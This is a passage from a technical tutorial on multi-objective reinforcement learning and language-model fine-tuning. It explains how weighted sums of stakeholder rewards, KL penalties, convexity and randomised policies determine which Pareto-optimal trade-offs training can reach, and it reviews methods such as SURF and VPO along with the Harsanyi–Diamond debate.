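where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and we are left with

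β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. As Kubo and colleagues point out, CAPQL's entropy bonus corresponds to a reference policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.

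Suppose the model can only give responses A and B, the reference model gives each half of the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then depends on the first weight as follows:

| First weight | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 |

Equal weights now make the coin flip the only optimum, whereas without the penalty every policy tied.

The right weights now also depend on the reference model. If that model gives A with probability 0.9, equal weights leave the probability unchanged, because both responses have the same weighted reward and the exponential factors cancel. To get each response half the time, the developer would have to lower the first weight to about 0.39.

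### Which front the penalty traces

When training includes a KL penalty, varying the weights traces the Pareto front of the *penalised* rewards, which are each stakeholder's average reward minus the same penalty. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum of these penalised rewards is the training objective. Each penalised reward is a concave function of the policy's probabilities, so the condition from the previous section, which is weaker than convexity, holds. Every point on the penalised front is therefore an optimum for some weights.

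With only A and B, the difference between the two fronts doesn't matter much, because every mixture of A and B is also Pareto optimal for the raw rewards. The difference matters once we add E. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and E equally often, β is 0.1 and the weights are equal. The optimal policy gives E 79% of the time and A and B about 11% each. Its raw reward vector is about (0.66, 0.66), which is worse for both friends than always giving E.

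In return, the penalty makes points along the edges reachable. At a first weight of 0.7, the optimal policy gives A and E about half the time each and B about 1% of the time. Its raw reward vector is (0.84, 0.36), close to the point (0.85, 0.35) that was hard to get before. Moving the first weight from 0.65 to 0.75 now gradually raises the probability of A from 37% to 62%.

A smaller β brings the optimal policies closer to the raw front but makes the weights harder to set. With A and B alone, keeping the probability of A between 0.4 and 0.6 requires a first weight between about 0.48 and 0.52 when β is 0.1, and between 0.498 and 0.502 when β is 0.01.

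The shift away from the raw front is a defect if the developer uses the penalty only to break ties, because it loses raw reward. But the penalised front is a reasonable target when staying close to the reference model is itself valuable, for example because the reward functions are unreliable for unusual responses.

### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven trade-offs

Evenly spaced weights don't reliably produce a representative selection of trade-offs, even when every choice of weights has a single optimum. In the table above, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 38 percentage points to the probability of A, while raising it from 0.7 to 1 adds less than 2.

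*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument that weighted sums reach all parts of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. The same geometry explains why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced solutions. The weights set the slope of a supporting line, and the optimum is the point where that line touches the curve. Where the curve is nearly straight, its slope hardly changes over a long distance, so a small change in the weights moves the optimum a long way. Where it bends sharply, a wide range of weights leads to almost the same point.

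In the earlier model with one adjustable setting x between 0 and 1 and the reward vector (x, 1 − x²), the optimum for a first weight w is x = w/(2(1 − w)), capped at 1. First weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 therefore return x = 0, 0.125, 0.33, 0.75, 1 and 1. The last two training runs produce the same policy, and the largest gap is in the middle of the front. To get x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the developer would need first weights of about 0, 0.29, 0.44, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67.

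Different weights often return the same endpoint. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), a sweep over weights on a convex front selected endpoints whenever no interior point had a tangent with the same slope as the supporting line.

### Adjusting the weights with SURF

In the last example we could calculate the right weights because we knew the formula for the front. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) propose *SURF* (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), a method for two rewards when the developer doesn't know the formula.

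The method starts with the speed at which the optimum moves along the front as the weight increases. Adding up this speed from weight 0 to weight w gives the distance travelled. Dividing that distance by the length of the whole front gives a fraction Φ(w), which rises from 0 to 1. To get N + 1 evenly spaced points, the developer uses the weights at which Φ(w) equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

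For a single prompt with a KL penalty, they derive a formula for the speed:

speed = √(w² + (1 − w)²) × (variance of r₁ − r₂ under the optimal policy) / β

Speed here means how fast the optimum moves along the penalised front. The variance is large when the policy often gives responses that favour different stakeholders, and small when it nearly always gives the same response. With only A and B and β = 0.1, the optimum moves about 13 times as fast when the first weight is 0.5 as when it is 0.7.

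In most problems Φ is unknown, so SURF estimates it in rounds. In the first round, SURF trains policies with evenly spaced weights. It then measures the distances between neighbouring reward vectors, fits a smooth curve for Φ through the cumulative distances, and moves the weights so that the next points should be more evenly spaced. Each policy continues training from its previous state, which saves computation. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N².

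The tests of SURF covered three control problems and one language-model task. In Deep Sea Treasure, more valuable treasures take the agent longer to reach. In Fishwood, the agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood. In Mountain Car, it drives a car with a weak engine out of a valley while trying to save time and avoid a penalised action. The table shows the ratio of the largest gap between neighbouring points to the smallest, which is 1 when the points are evenly spaced.

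| Task | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain Car | 74.96 | 3.75 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 5.89 | 2.93 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, evenly spaced weights produced many nearly identical policies, and SURF more than doubled the hypervolume. Spacing the resulting points evenly is not enough, however. In the same task, averaging the parameters of the two policies trained at the endpoints gave points that were almost evenly spaced (a gap ratio of 1.04) but not on the front.

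For the summaries, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They trained six policies with each method, each with a KL penalty with β = 0.05 and the same number of epochs. SURF raised the hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03 and reduced the standard deviation of the gaps from 65% of their mean to 30%. The result was almost the same when they measured the raw rewards without the penalty.

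This evidence is encouraging but limited. SURF's gap ratio varied widely, with a mean of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 5.35. That variation is across ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts each, so it doesn't show how much the results would change between training runs.

SURF also can't solve the problem of ties. Its theory assumes that each weight has a unique optimum and that changing the weight always moves that optimum. On the triangle without a penalty, the optimum stays at a corner for almost all weights, so no schedule of weights would space the points evenly along the edges. The KL penalty has to smooth the front before SURF can space the points evenly.

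With more stakeholders, covering the front also takes many more training runs. Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026), in *SURFACE*, extend the method to any number of rewards and let the developer ask for more points in some regions of the front than in others. For N adjustable weight vectors and M rewards, they prove an error floor proportional to N^(−2/(M−1)). Cutting this floor to a quarter takes twice as many weight vectors with two rewards and sixteen times as many with five, and each vector needs its own policy.

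## What weighted sums miss when the achievable set is not convex

When the achievable set is not convex, there may be no weights for which a given Pareto-optimal trade-off maximises the weighted sum, and then neither a better optimiser nor a finer search over weights can help.

An achievable reward vector is *supported* if it maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights, not all zero. A Pareto-optimal vector that maximises no such sum, such as the hurried visit D, is *unsupported*. A supported vector may tie with others for the maximum, as the coin flip between A and B does.

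### Sweeping the weights

Suppose again that the model always gives the same response to the afternoon prompt, but that it can learn only A, B or D, where D is worth 0.4 to each friend. The friends might well choose D, because only D gives both of them something. The table shows the weighted sums as the first friend's weight rises from 0 to 1.

| First weight | A | B | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
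| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A and B |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | A |

The optimum switches from B to A when the first weight passes 0.5, and D is never optimal. D has the second-highest score when the weights are very uneven, but the lowest when the first weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who evens out the weights to get a compromise therefore makes D, the compromise, score lowest. Under GRPO with equal weights, training would make D less likely whenever the group of samples also contained A or B.

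A developer can't tell from a jump like this what went wrong, because the optimum also jumped, from E to A, on the triangle in the previous section. All the points between E and A were optimal at the weight where that jump happened, whereas here only A and B tie.

A small improvement would make D reachable. At (0.49, 0.49), it would still lose for every choice of weights. At (0.5, 0.5), it would tie with A and B under equal weights, and at (0.51, 0.51), it would be the only optimum when the first weight is between 0.49 and 0.51.

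### Weighted sums and the convex hull

Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal trade-offs when the achievable set is not convex because a weighted sum has the same maximum on a set as on the set's convex hull. Every point in the hull is an average of achievable points, some of which may count more than others. Its weighted sum is the same average of their weighted sums, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

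A Pareto-optimal point is unsupported if and only if some point in the convex hull is strictly better for every stakeholder. If such a hull point exists, then for any weights it has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal point, and so does at least one of the achievable points it averages. If none exists, the separation argument from the section on the hyperplane theorem applies to the hull and gives weights for which the Pareto-optimal point maximizes the weighted sum.

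D fails the test because (0.5, 0.5) is in the hull and is better for both friends. The model can't earn (0.5, 0.5) with a single fixed response, so D remains Pareto optimal. D would no longer be Pareto optimal if the model could choose between A and B at random, which the next section covers.

*Pareto-depth for Multiple-query Image Retrieval* (2014) shows that the same limit applies outside reinforcement learning, to search results. When a weighted sum of two criteria ranks the items, only Pareto-optimal items on the boundary of the convex hull can rank first.

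### What non-convexity does and doesn't imply

The supporting hyperplane theorem covers only convex sets, so it can't explain why weighted sums fail on non-convex ones. We know that D is unsupported from its score, not from the theorem. By a converse theorem, a closed set is convex if it has an interior and a supporting hyperplane at every boundary point. A non-convex closed set with an interior must therefore have a boundary point with no supporting hyperplane, but that point need not be Pareto optimal. The converse also doesn't apply to A, B and D, because three separate points have no interior.

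Perez, Mostaghim and colleagues write in *Multi-Objective Monte Carlo Tree Search for Real-Time Games* that weighted sums "fail to find optimal solutions" when the Pareto front is non-convex. This is too strong, because strictly positive weights always select a point on the front, whatever the shape of the set, and sometimes every point on the front wins for some weights. For example, if the options are A, B and E (the small museum on the beach), each wins for some weights even if the model can't mix them.

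Some researchers deliberately build test problems this way. *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2022) describes Fruit Tree Navigation, in which an agent walks down a binary tree to a leaf that carries six rewards. The designers chose the rewards so that every leaf is best for some way of combining them. The claim by Perez and colleagues is closer to the truth for two stakeholders and a front without gaps. If such a front has a dent, weighted sums miss the Pareto-optimal points in it because they lie below the hull.

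The local shape of the front doesn't determine whether a point is supported either. Suppose the model can learn many variants of the hurried visit, whose reward vectors fill a small disc of radius 0.05 around D. The front now includes the disc's upper-right arc, which bulges outwards as a convex front does. Each point on the arc has a higher weighted sum than its neighbours for some choice of weights. But nothing in the disc gives either friend more than 0.45, so no weighted sum there exceeds 0.45. A or B always scores at least 0.5, so the whole arc is unsupported. To reach the line between A and B, the disc would need a radius of about 0.14.

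A training method that only makes small improvements might still stop on the arc if it started there, because the arc contains a local maximum. The result would then depend on the starting point as well as the weights.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The best-known example of missed trade-offs is Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world that Vamplew and colleagues proposed as a benchmark in 2011. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. A submarine starts in the top-left corner and moves one square at a time until it reaches one of ten treasures. One reward is the value of the treasure, and the other is −1 for every step. More valuable treasures are further away, so the shortest route to each of the ten is Pareto optimal.

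A weighted sum can select only the nearest and furthest of the ten treasures. With weight w on treasure and 1 − w on time, a treasure worth T that takes n steps to reach scores wT − (1 − w)n. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes 1 step, and the furthest is worth 124 and takes 19. They tie when 123w = 18(1 − w), so w is about 0.128. Both then score −0.74, while the best of the other eight scores −2.36. Raising w from there increases the score of the furthest treasure the most, and lowering it reduces the score of the nearest treasure the least, so one of these two scores highest at every weight.

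The table shows how far the treasures are from being supported. The last column gives the number of steps at which each treasure would lie on the straight line between the two extremes.

| Treasure | Steps needed | Steps on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 14 | 8.2 |
| 74 | 17 | 11.7 |

The treasures worth 16 and 50 are real cases of the bump around D. The treasure worth 16 takes 9 steps, fewer than the 10.5 steps on the line between its neighbours, worth 8 and 24. It therefore sticks out from the front locally, as does the treasure worth 50, but neither is supported. A weighted sum misses far more than the three of ten points that Cassimon and colleagues say form local concavities.

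Experimental results match the calculation. In *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013) trained agents with eleven weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the agents found only the treasures worth 1 and 124. One of the baselines in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also found only the extremes.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the test with eleven weight settings, tuned hyperparameters and ten random seeds, and got the same two treasures. They suggest that weighted sums may be biased towards certain regions, and that the other settings either led to no optimal solution or repeated one. The shape of the achievable set is enough to explain the result. Their experiment discounted rewards by 10% per step, which moves the tie between the nearest and furthest treasures to a treasure weight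 of about 0.303. A perfect optimiser would therefore return the nearest treasure for the four lowest weights and the furthest for the other seven.

Their results also show that a summary measure can hide the problem. The weighted sums found two of the ten treasures but reached 97% of the best possible hypervolume, because the reference point was so far away that the two extremes covered most of the region.

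Eight of the fourteen publications compared in a 2022 survey by Cassimon and colleagues used Deep Sea Treasure, more than used any other benchmark. But the benchmark no longer always has a non-convex front. The current version in MO-Gymnasium uses a convex map by default, and users have to select the concave one. A good result for weighted sums on Deep Sea Treasure therefore means little unless we know which map the researchers used.

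### Vector Policy Optimization

The same gap can appear between single responses from a language model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that next to responses worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), a response worth (0.49, 0.49) is Pareto optimal but loses under every weighting. They call this a blind spot of every method that scores responses only through weighted sums, including their own. (Their definition of "supported" is stricter than the one above, because it requires a response to be the *only* best one for some weights.)

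Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) trains a model to cover many supported trade-offs at once. The model writes three answers in a single output, so it can take earlier answers into account when writing later ones. VPO then draws 100 random sets of weights and finds the highest score among the three answers under each set. The average of these highest scores is the reward for the whole output, and GRPO trains the model on this reward.

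We can work out this reward for the afternoon prompt, averaging over all possible weights:

| Answers in the set | Reward |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.58 |
| A and B | 0.75 |
| A, B and D | 0.75 |
| A, B and E | 0.79 |

Adding E to A and B raises the reward because E is the best answer for intermediate weights, while adding D leaves the reward unchanged. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove more generally that if the set is large enough to hold every response that is supported in their sense, the best sets contain all of them, and no other response is needed.

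VPO is meant to help systems that generate many candidates and then pick the best one under *fixed* weights. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, the best of 30 candidates scored 0.83 on average with VPO, 0.80 with a baseline that trains directly for the best of several samples, and 0.73 with ordinary GRPO. VPO does less well without search. On programming problems, GRPO was better when each model had only one attempt.

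A maze task tests trade-offs more directly, because the step limit lets a route reach the gold or the diamonds but not both. The best of 30 candidates scored 0.59 with VPO and 0.43 with GRPO, whose candidates were nearly identical. The untrained model scored 0.71 with 30 attempts, more than any trained model, so training lowered this score, and VPO lowered it less than GRPO did. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained a model that received the weights in its prompt, but it ignored them and scored 0.21 whether they were fixed or random. They trained each method only once per task, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

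## How randomised policies make the achievable set convex

If the model can randomise its answer to the afternoon prompt, the hurried visit D is no longer Pareto optimal. Returning A half the time and B half the time gives the two friends expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which is better for both than the (0.4, 0.4) from D.

The same reasoning applies to any list of responses. If the responses have reward vectors v₁, …, vₖ and the model gives them with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the model's reward vector is the weighted average p₁v₁ + … + pₖvₖ. If the model can use any probabilities, these averages fill the convex hull of v₁, …, vₖ. For A, B and D, the hull is a triangle whose Pareto front is the edge from A to B.

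Randomising removes D from the Pareto front rather than helping a weighted sum select it. A Pareto-optimal point is unsupported only if some point in the convex hull is better for everyone, and a model that can randomise can achieve that better point. Every unsupported point therefore stops being Pareto-optimal, and every point that remains on the front maximises some weighted sum, though points in the middle of an edge still tie with their neighbours.

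### Mixtures

A mixture is a policy that picks one of several policies at random and then follows it. Its reward vector is the average of their reward vectors, weighted by the probability of picking each one. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the submarine could head for the furthest treasure 40% of the time and the nearest one 60% of the time. On average, it would collect about 50 in 8.2 steps, while the direct route to the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps.

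Roijers and colleagues conclude that a developer who allows random policies only has to find enough deterministic policies to include a best one for every choice of weights. Mixtures of these policies make up the rest of the front. But the policies in a mixture have to be neighbours on the front. Suppose the model can also suggest the small museum on the beach, E. Mixing A with E gives Pareto-optimal results, but mixing A with B gives at best (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for both friends than E's (0.7, 0.7).

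Alternating between actions can have much the same effect as choosing a policy at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) in which an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Always taking the third action then earns (10, 10) in total. Alternating between the first two earns about (15.8, 14.2), while picking one of them with equal probability at the start and always repeating it earns (15, 15) on average. Alternating beats always taking the third action on both rewards whenever rewards keep more than half their value from one step to the next.

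### Sequential decisions

An agent that follows a mixture has to remember which policy it picked. In a standard sequential problem it can get the same average rewards without this memory, by making a new random choice at each step.

Suppose the two friends are on holiday. Each day the model sends them either to the beach, worth (0, 1), or to a distant museum, worth (1, 0), which ends the holiday. Each day's rewards count half as much as the previous day's. Choosing the museum on the first day earns (1, 0). Choosing the beach every day earns (0, 2), because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Flipping a fair coin at the start to decide which of these two policies to follow earns (0.5, 1) on average.

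To find a policy without memory that does the same, we count how often each policy takes each action. The *state-action frequency* μ(s, a) is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards. A policy's reward vector is then

sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

where r(s, a) lists the stakeholders' rewards for that action. In the example, always choosing the museum gives frequencies of 1 for the museum and 0 for the beach, and always choosing the beach gives 0 and 2. The averages are 0.5 and 1, so the museum accounts for a third of the total. A model that chooses the museum with probability 1/3 on each day of the holiday has exactly these frequencies and earns (0.5, 1).

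The probability is 1/3 rather than 1/2 because the policy that always chooses the beach makes more decisions. Choosing the museum with probability 1/2 each day earns about (0.67, 0.67), which is a different trade-off on the same line.

This works in general because the possible frequencies form a polytope. They can't be negative, and they must satisfy one linear equation per state, which sets the state's total frequency equal to the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states. Conversely, any numbers that meet these conditions are the frequencies of some *stationary* policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. We find those probabilities by dividing each action's frequency in a state by the state's total, as we did for the museum.

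Grand-Clément uses this in Theorem 4.2 of *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which covers problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. If all stakeholders' rewards arise in the same environment, the achievable set is a polytope, the convex hull of the reward vectors of the deterministic stationary policies. Stationary random policies can reach every point in it, so policies that also use the past can't achieve any other reward vectors. The proof uses the fact that the reward vector is a linear function of the frequencies. Linear functions map polytopes to polytopes, and the corners of the polytope of frequencies belong to deterministic stationary policies.

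Because the set is a polytope, strictly positive weights are enough to reach its whole front.

Text generation fits this framework. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action extends the text. If the length is limited, there are finitely many states. The theorem therefore applies to a language model that can represent any probability distribution over next tokens in every state, but not to one too small to represent the distributions it needs.

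### How the belief in irregular sets gave way

Lu and colleagues write that researchers believed for more than a decade that stationary policies give irregular achievable sets, and that this belief was the key reason they thought weighted sums could not find every Pareto-optimal policy. They name the survey by Roijers and colleagues as one source of the belief. But the survey contains the argument about mixtures and reports that Wakuta (1999) proved a similar result with stationary random policies. It also says that developers need methods for finding the whole Pareto front only when they insist on deterministic policies and users' preferences may be non-linear.

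Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1995 that the achievable set is convex if policies may change over time. They also showed that, with one main reward and M others, an agent needs at most M random actions to reach any point on the front. After some number of steps, it can follow a fixed deterministic policy.

Lu and colleagues gave two proofs for stationary policies. The first is based on how a policy's reward vector moves when the policy changes slightly. In their two-state example from earlier, an agent that starts in the first state and chooses evenly between the actions in each state has the value (8.25, 5.25). Changing the probabilities in only one state always helps one stakeholder and hurts the other. But both gain if the agent always takes the action worth (10, 1) in the second state and raises the probability of the action worth (1, 5) in the first from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives the value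 (8.9, 5.6).

They prove that if a policy's value doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the rewards, even one with negative weights, then small changes to the policy in several states at once can move the value in any direction. So the value can move in a straight line to any other such value without leaving the achievable set, which makes the set convex.

The second proof uses the state-action frequencies. Lu and colleagues credit Kallenberg's 1983 work with showing that these form a convex set. That work studied constrained decision problems, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping others above given limits. Grand-Clément traces the underlying linear programme back to 1960. So the researchers who thought the sets were irregular could have found the answer in the work on constrained problems.

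The belief that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal trade-offs is correct for deterministic policies, whose reward vectors are separate points. In experiments on Deep Sea Treasure, weighted sums found only two of the ten treasures. This result doesn't contradict the convexity theorem, because the theorem covers randomised policies and the agents looked for a single fixed route.

### Stakeholders who disagree about how the world works

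So far, the stakeholders have wanted different things but agreed about what each action leads to. The result changes if they also disagree about this. Example 4.4 in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* has two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects. We can tell it as a story about two friends at a fork in the road.

The first friend believes that the north road leads to a museum, worth 1 to them, and that the south road loops back to the fork. The second friend believes that the south road leads to a beach, worth 4 to them, and that the north road loops back. Rewards lose half their value with each return to the fork. Each friend judges the model's policy by their own beliefs.

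If the model takes the north road with the same probability x at every visit to the fork, its reward vector is

(2x/(1 + x), 8(1 − x)/(2 − x))

As x varies, these points trace a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0), which is not a convex set. For example, x = 0.5 gives about (0.67, 2.67).

A model that remembers which road it has tried can do better. The table shows four plans.

| Plan | First friend | Second friend |
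|---|---|---|
| South every time | 0 | 4 |
| South, then north | 1/2 | 4 |
| North, then south | 1 | 2 |
| North every time | 1 | 0 |

With "south, then north", the second friend expects to reach the beach at once, and the first expects to loop back and reach the museum at half its value. Choosing randomly among the four plans can reach any point in the quadrilateral whose corners are the plans' values. Its Pareto front is the edge from (1/2, 4) to (1, 2), so every Pareto-optimal plan tries both roads. If the model flips a coin to choose the first road and then takes the other one, it gets (0.75, 3), which is better for both friends than the (0.67, 2.67) it gets by flipping a coin each time.

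These gains exist only because the friends disagree. At most one of them can be right about the roads, so they can't both get what they expect.

The second part of Theorem 4.2 covers the case where the environments differ. The achievable set is still convex if policies may depend on the whole history, but may not be convex for stationary policies. To prove convexity, we need a single policy that imitates a mixture of two policies in every environment at once. After each history, the new policy averages the two policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to the policy that was more likely to have taken the actions so far. Every history then has the same probability as under the mixture. The construction uses only the policies' own action probabilities, so it works whatever each stakeholder believes about the environment.

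In Example 4.4, the stationary policies' curve bulges outwards, so every point on it still maximises some weighted sum among stationary policies. Having no memory only puts better trade-offs out of reach. But the curve can also bend inwards. Suppose the first friend believes that the north road offers something worth 1 to them every day and that the south road ends the trip, while the second believes the reverse. Always going north earns (2, 0) and always going south earns (0, 2). Flipping one coin at the start and sticking to the result earns (1, 1), but flipping a new coin every day earns only about (0.67, 0.67), because each friend expects the trip to end soon. All the random stationary policies fall below the line between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so weighted sums over stationary policies select only the two extremes. The model could restore convexity by remembering which road it took on the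 first day.

Even when the set is convex, finding the best policy can be impractical. Grand-Clément notes that with two different environments, maximising the equally weighted sum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### Fixed responses to many prompts

A deterministic model can also come close to convexity if it faces many prompts, because it can favour different stakeholders on different prompts.

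Suppose the model faces N equally common versions of the afternoon prompt, with the same rewards for A, B and D in each, and gives one fixed response to each version. With two versions, it can return A for one and B for the other, which earns exactly (0.5, 0.5). With three versions, the most even result comes from returning A, B and D once each, which earns about (0.467, 0.467). This point is still unsupported, but it is only 0.033 below the line from A to B for each friend, whereas D alone is 0.1 below. With 101 versions, the most even result is about 0.001 below the line.

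The Shapley–Folkman theorem shows that the gap shrinks like this in general. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved the underlying result, which Ross Starr first published in 1969. The theorem implies that we can achieve any reward vector in the convex hull of what fixed responses can achieve by fixing the response to all but at most n prompts, where n is the number of stakeholders, and randomising on the rest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all N prompts are equally common, replacing one of these random choices with a fixed response changes each stakeholder's average reward by at most 1/N, so replacing all of them changes it by at most n/N. With two stakeholders and 1,000 prompts, this is 0.002.

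The bound requires that no prompt be too common. If one prompt makes up 30% of the traffic, a fixed response to it can leave a large gap no matter how many other prompts there are. The model must also be able to choose its response to each prompt separately.

Differences between prompts can also make the weights easier to set. With identical prompts, every response switches from B to A when the first weight passes 0.5. Suppose instead that the museum's value to the first friend is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, depending on the exhibition, while the beach is always worth 1 to the second friend. The best policy sends the friends to the museum on 33% of prompts when the first weight is 0.6 and on 57% when it is 0.7. Each prompt still has a weight at which the two options tie, but that weight differs between prompts, so the average over prompts changes gradually.

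### Scoring averages and scoring outcomes

All these results concern average rewards, so whether a mixture is a good compromise depends on whether the stakeholders care about averages or about each individual outcome.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. Before it has to recharge, the taxi can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, for rewards of (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The (1, 1) option doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the two rewards. A randomised policy that serves only the first neighbourhood with probability 0.4 and only the second with probability 0.6 earns (1.2, 1.2) on average. This is better for both neighbourhoods than (1, 1) on average, but each time the policy is run, one of them gets no rides.

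Suppose we score a reward vector by the square root of the product of its entries, which favours balance. There are two ways to apply this score to a random policy:

- *Scoring averages* means averaging the rewards first and then applying the score. The mixture gets 1.2, and one ride in each neighbourhood gets 1.
- *Scoring each outcome* means applying the score to each day's rewards and then averaging. The mixture gets 0, because each day's product is 0, and one ride in each neighbourhood still gets 1.

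Researchers call these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. For a weighted sum they are equal, because the weighted sum of the averages is the average of the weighted sums. For any other score they can differ, and for a concave score such as this one, the expected scalarised return is never the higher of the two.

The afternoon prompt shows how much depends on this choice. Here the score is the product of the two rewards.

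| Policy | Equally weighted sum | Scoring averages | Scoring each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always D | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The coin flip beats D if we score average rewards. If we score each outcome separately, D is the best compromise, even though allowing randomisation had removed it from the Pareto front.

Hayes and colleagues suggest asking how people will use the policy. A commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late arrivals by arriving early on other days, so averages matter. A commuter who is fined for every late arrival needs each journey to go well. Similarly, friends who ask the model for a plan every weekend may be happy with a coin flip, since each will get their way about half the time, but a coin flip is less convincing if they have only one afternoon together. Some outcomes are unacceptable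 even if they are rare and the average is good, such as a reservoir policy opening the dam gates and flooding the town below.

### Attitudes to risk

A stakeholder may dislike a coin flip simply because it is risky. The developer can build this attitude into the reward function without losing convexity, usually by replacing the reward r with a utility u(r), where u is concave for someone who dislikes risk.

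Suppose each friend's utility is the square root of their reward. A and B are still worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), but D is now worth about (0.63, 0.63), which is better for both friends than the (0.5, 0.5) they get from the coin flip. The achievable set is still the convex hull of the three responses' vectors, because each entry in a policy's vector is an average over responses. D is now a supported point, and it is the only optimum when the first weight is between about 0.37 and 0.63.

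In tasks with many steps, the utility has to apply to the total reward, which is not the same as adding up the utilities at each step. The best policy may then depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Peng and colleagues show this using the product of two rewards as the utility. An agent that considers only future rewards would prefer a plan worth (1, 1) to one worth (10, 0), since the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already earned (0, 10), the second plan brings the total to (10, 10), with a product of 100, while the first brings it to (1, 11), with a product of 11. A language model that gets one reward for its complete response avoids this problem if its utility also applies to the complete response.

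A concern that every outcome be fair can't be built into a friend's reward this way, because it depends on what both friends get at once. It also can't be expressed as a function of the average rewards. A coin flip between A and B gives the same average rewards as a single response worth 0.5 to each friend, but only the single response treats both friends equally every time.

### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

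The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. His proof makes three assumptions about lotteries over social outcomes. Each person ranks lotteries by their own average utility, society ranks them by the average of its own utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is.

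If we read each reward as a person's utility, we can prove this in a few steps. By the indifference assumption, society gives policies with the same reward vector the same score, so the score depends only on the reward vector. Because society ranks lotteries by average utility, its score for a mixture of policies is the average of the policies' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Any function with this property on a convex set of reward vectors is a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, we can choose nonnegative weights.

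Harsanyi's result goes further than the supporting hyperplane theorem, which guarantees weights for each Pareto-optimal point separately. In Harsanyi's result, society ranks every policy using the same fixed weights.

### Diamond's objection and the replies

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 with an example similar to the choice between A and B. Suppose society can benefit either of two people and is indifferent about which. Diamond thought it should strictly prefer flipping a coin to picking one of them, because the coin gives the other person a fair chance. No weighted sum can express this preference, because if A and B have the same score, a coin flip between them has that score too. Diamond accepted Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals but denied that society must rank lotteries by average utility.

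In 1975 Harsanyi replied that social choices must meet the same standards of rationality as individual choices under risk. One argument for this view is that a society that prefers a coin flip to either certain outcome would never decide. If the coin came up "museum", society would face the certain outcome A and want to flip again, and the same would be true after every flip. Mark Machina answered this argument in 1989 with the example of a mother who flips a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She has no reason to flip again, because the child who lost has already had a fair chance. Her preference is consistent as long as she takes the past flip into account.

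A language model that draws a new response each time may not be able to do this. The friend who wanted the beach can keep asking for another answer until the beach comes up, so the coin flip is no longer fair.

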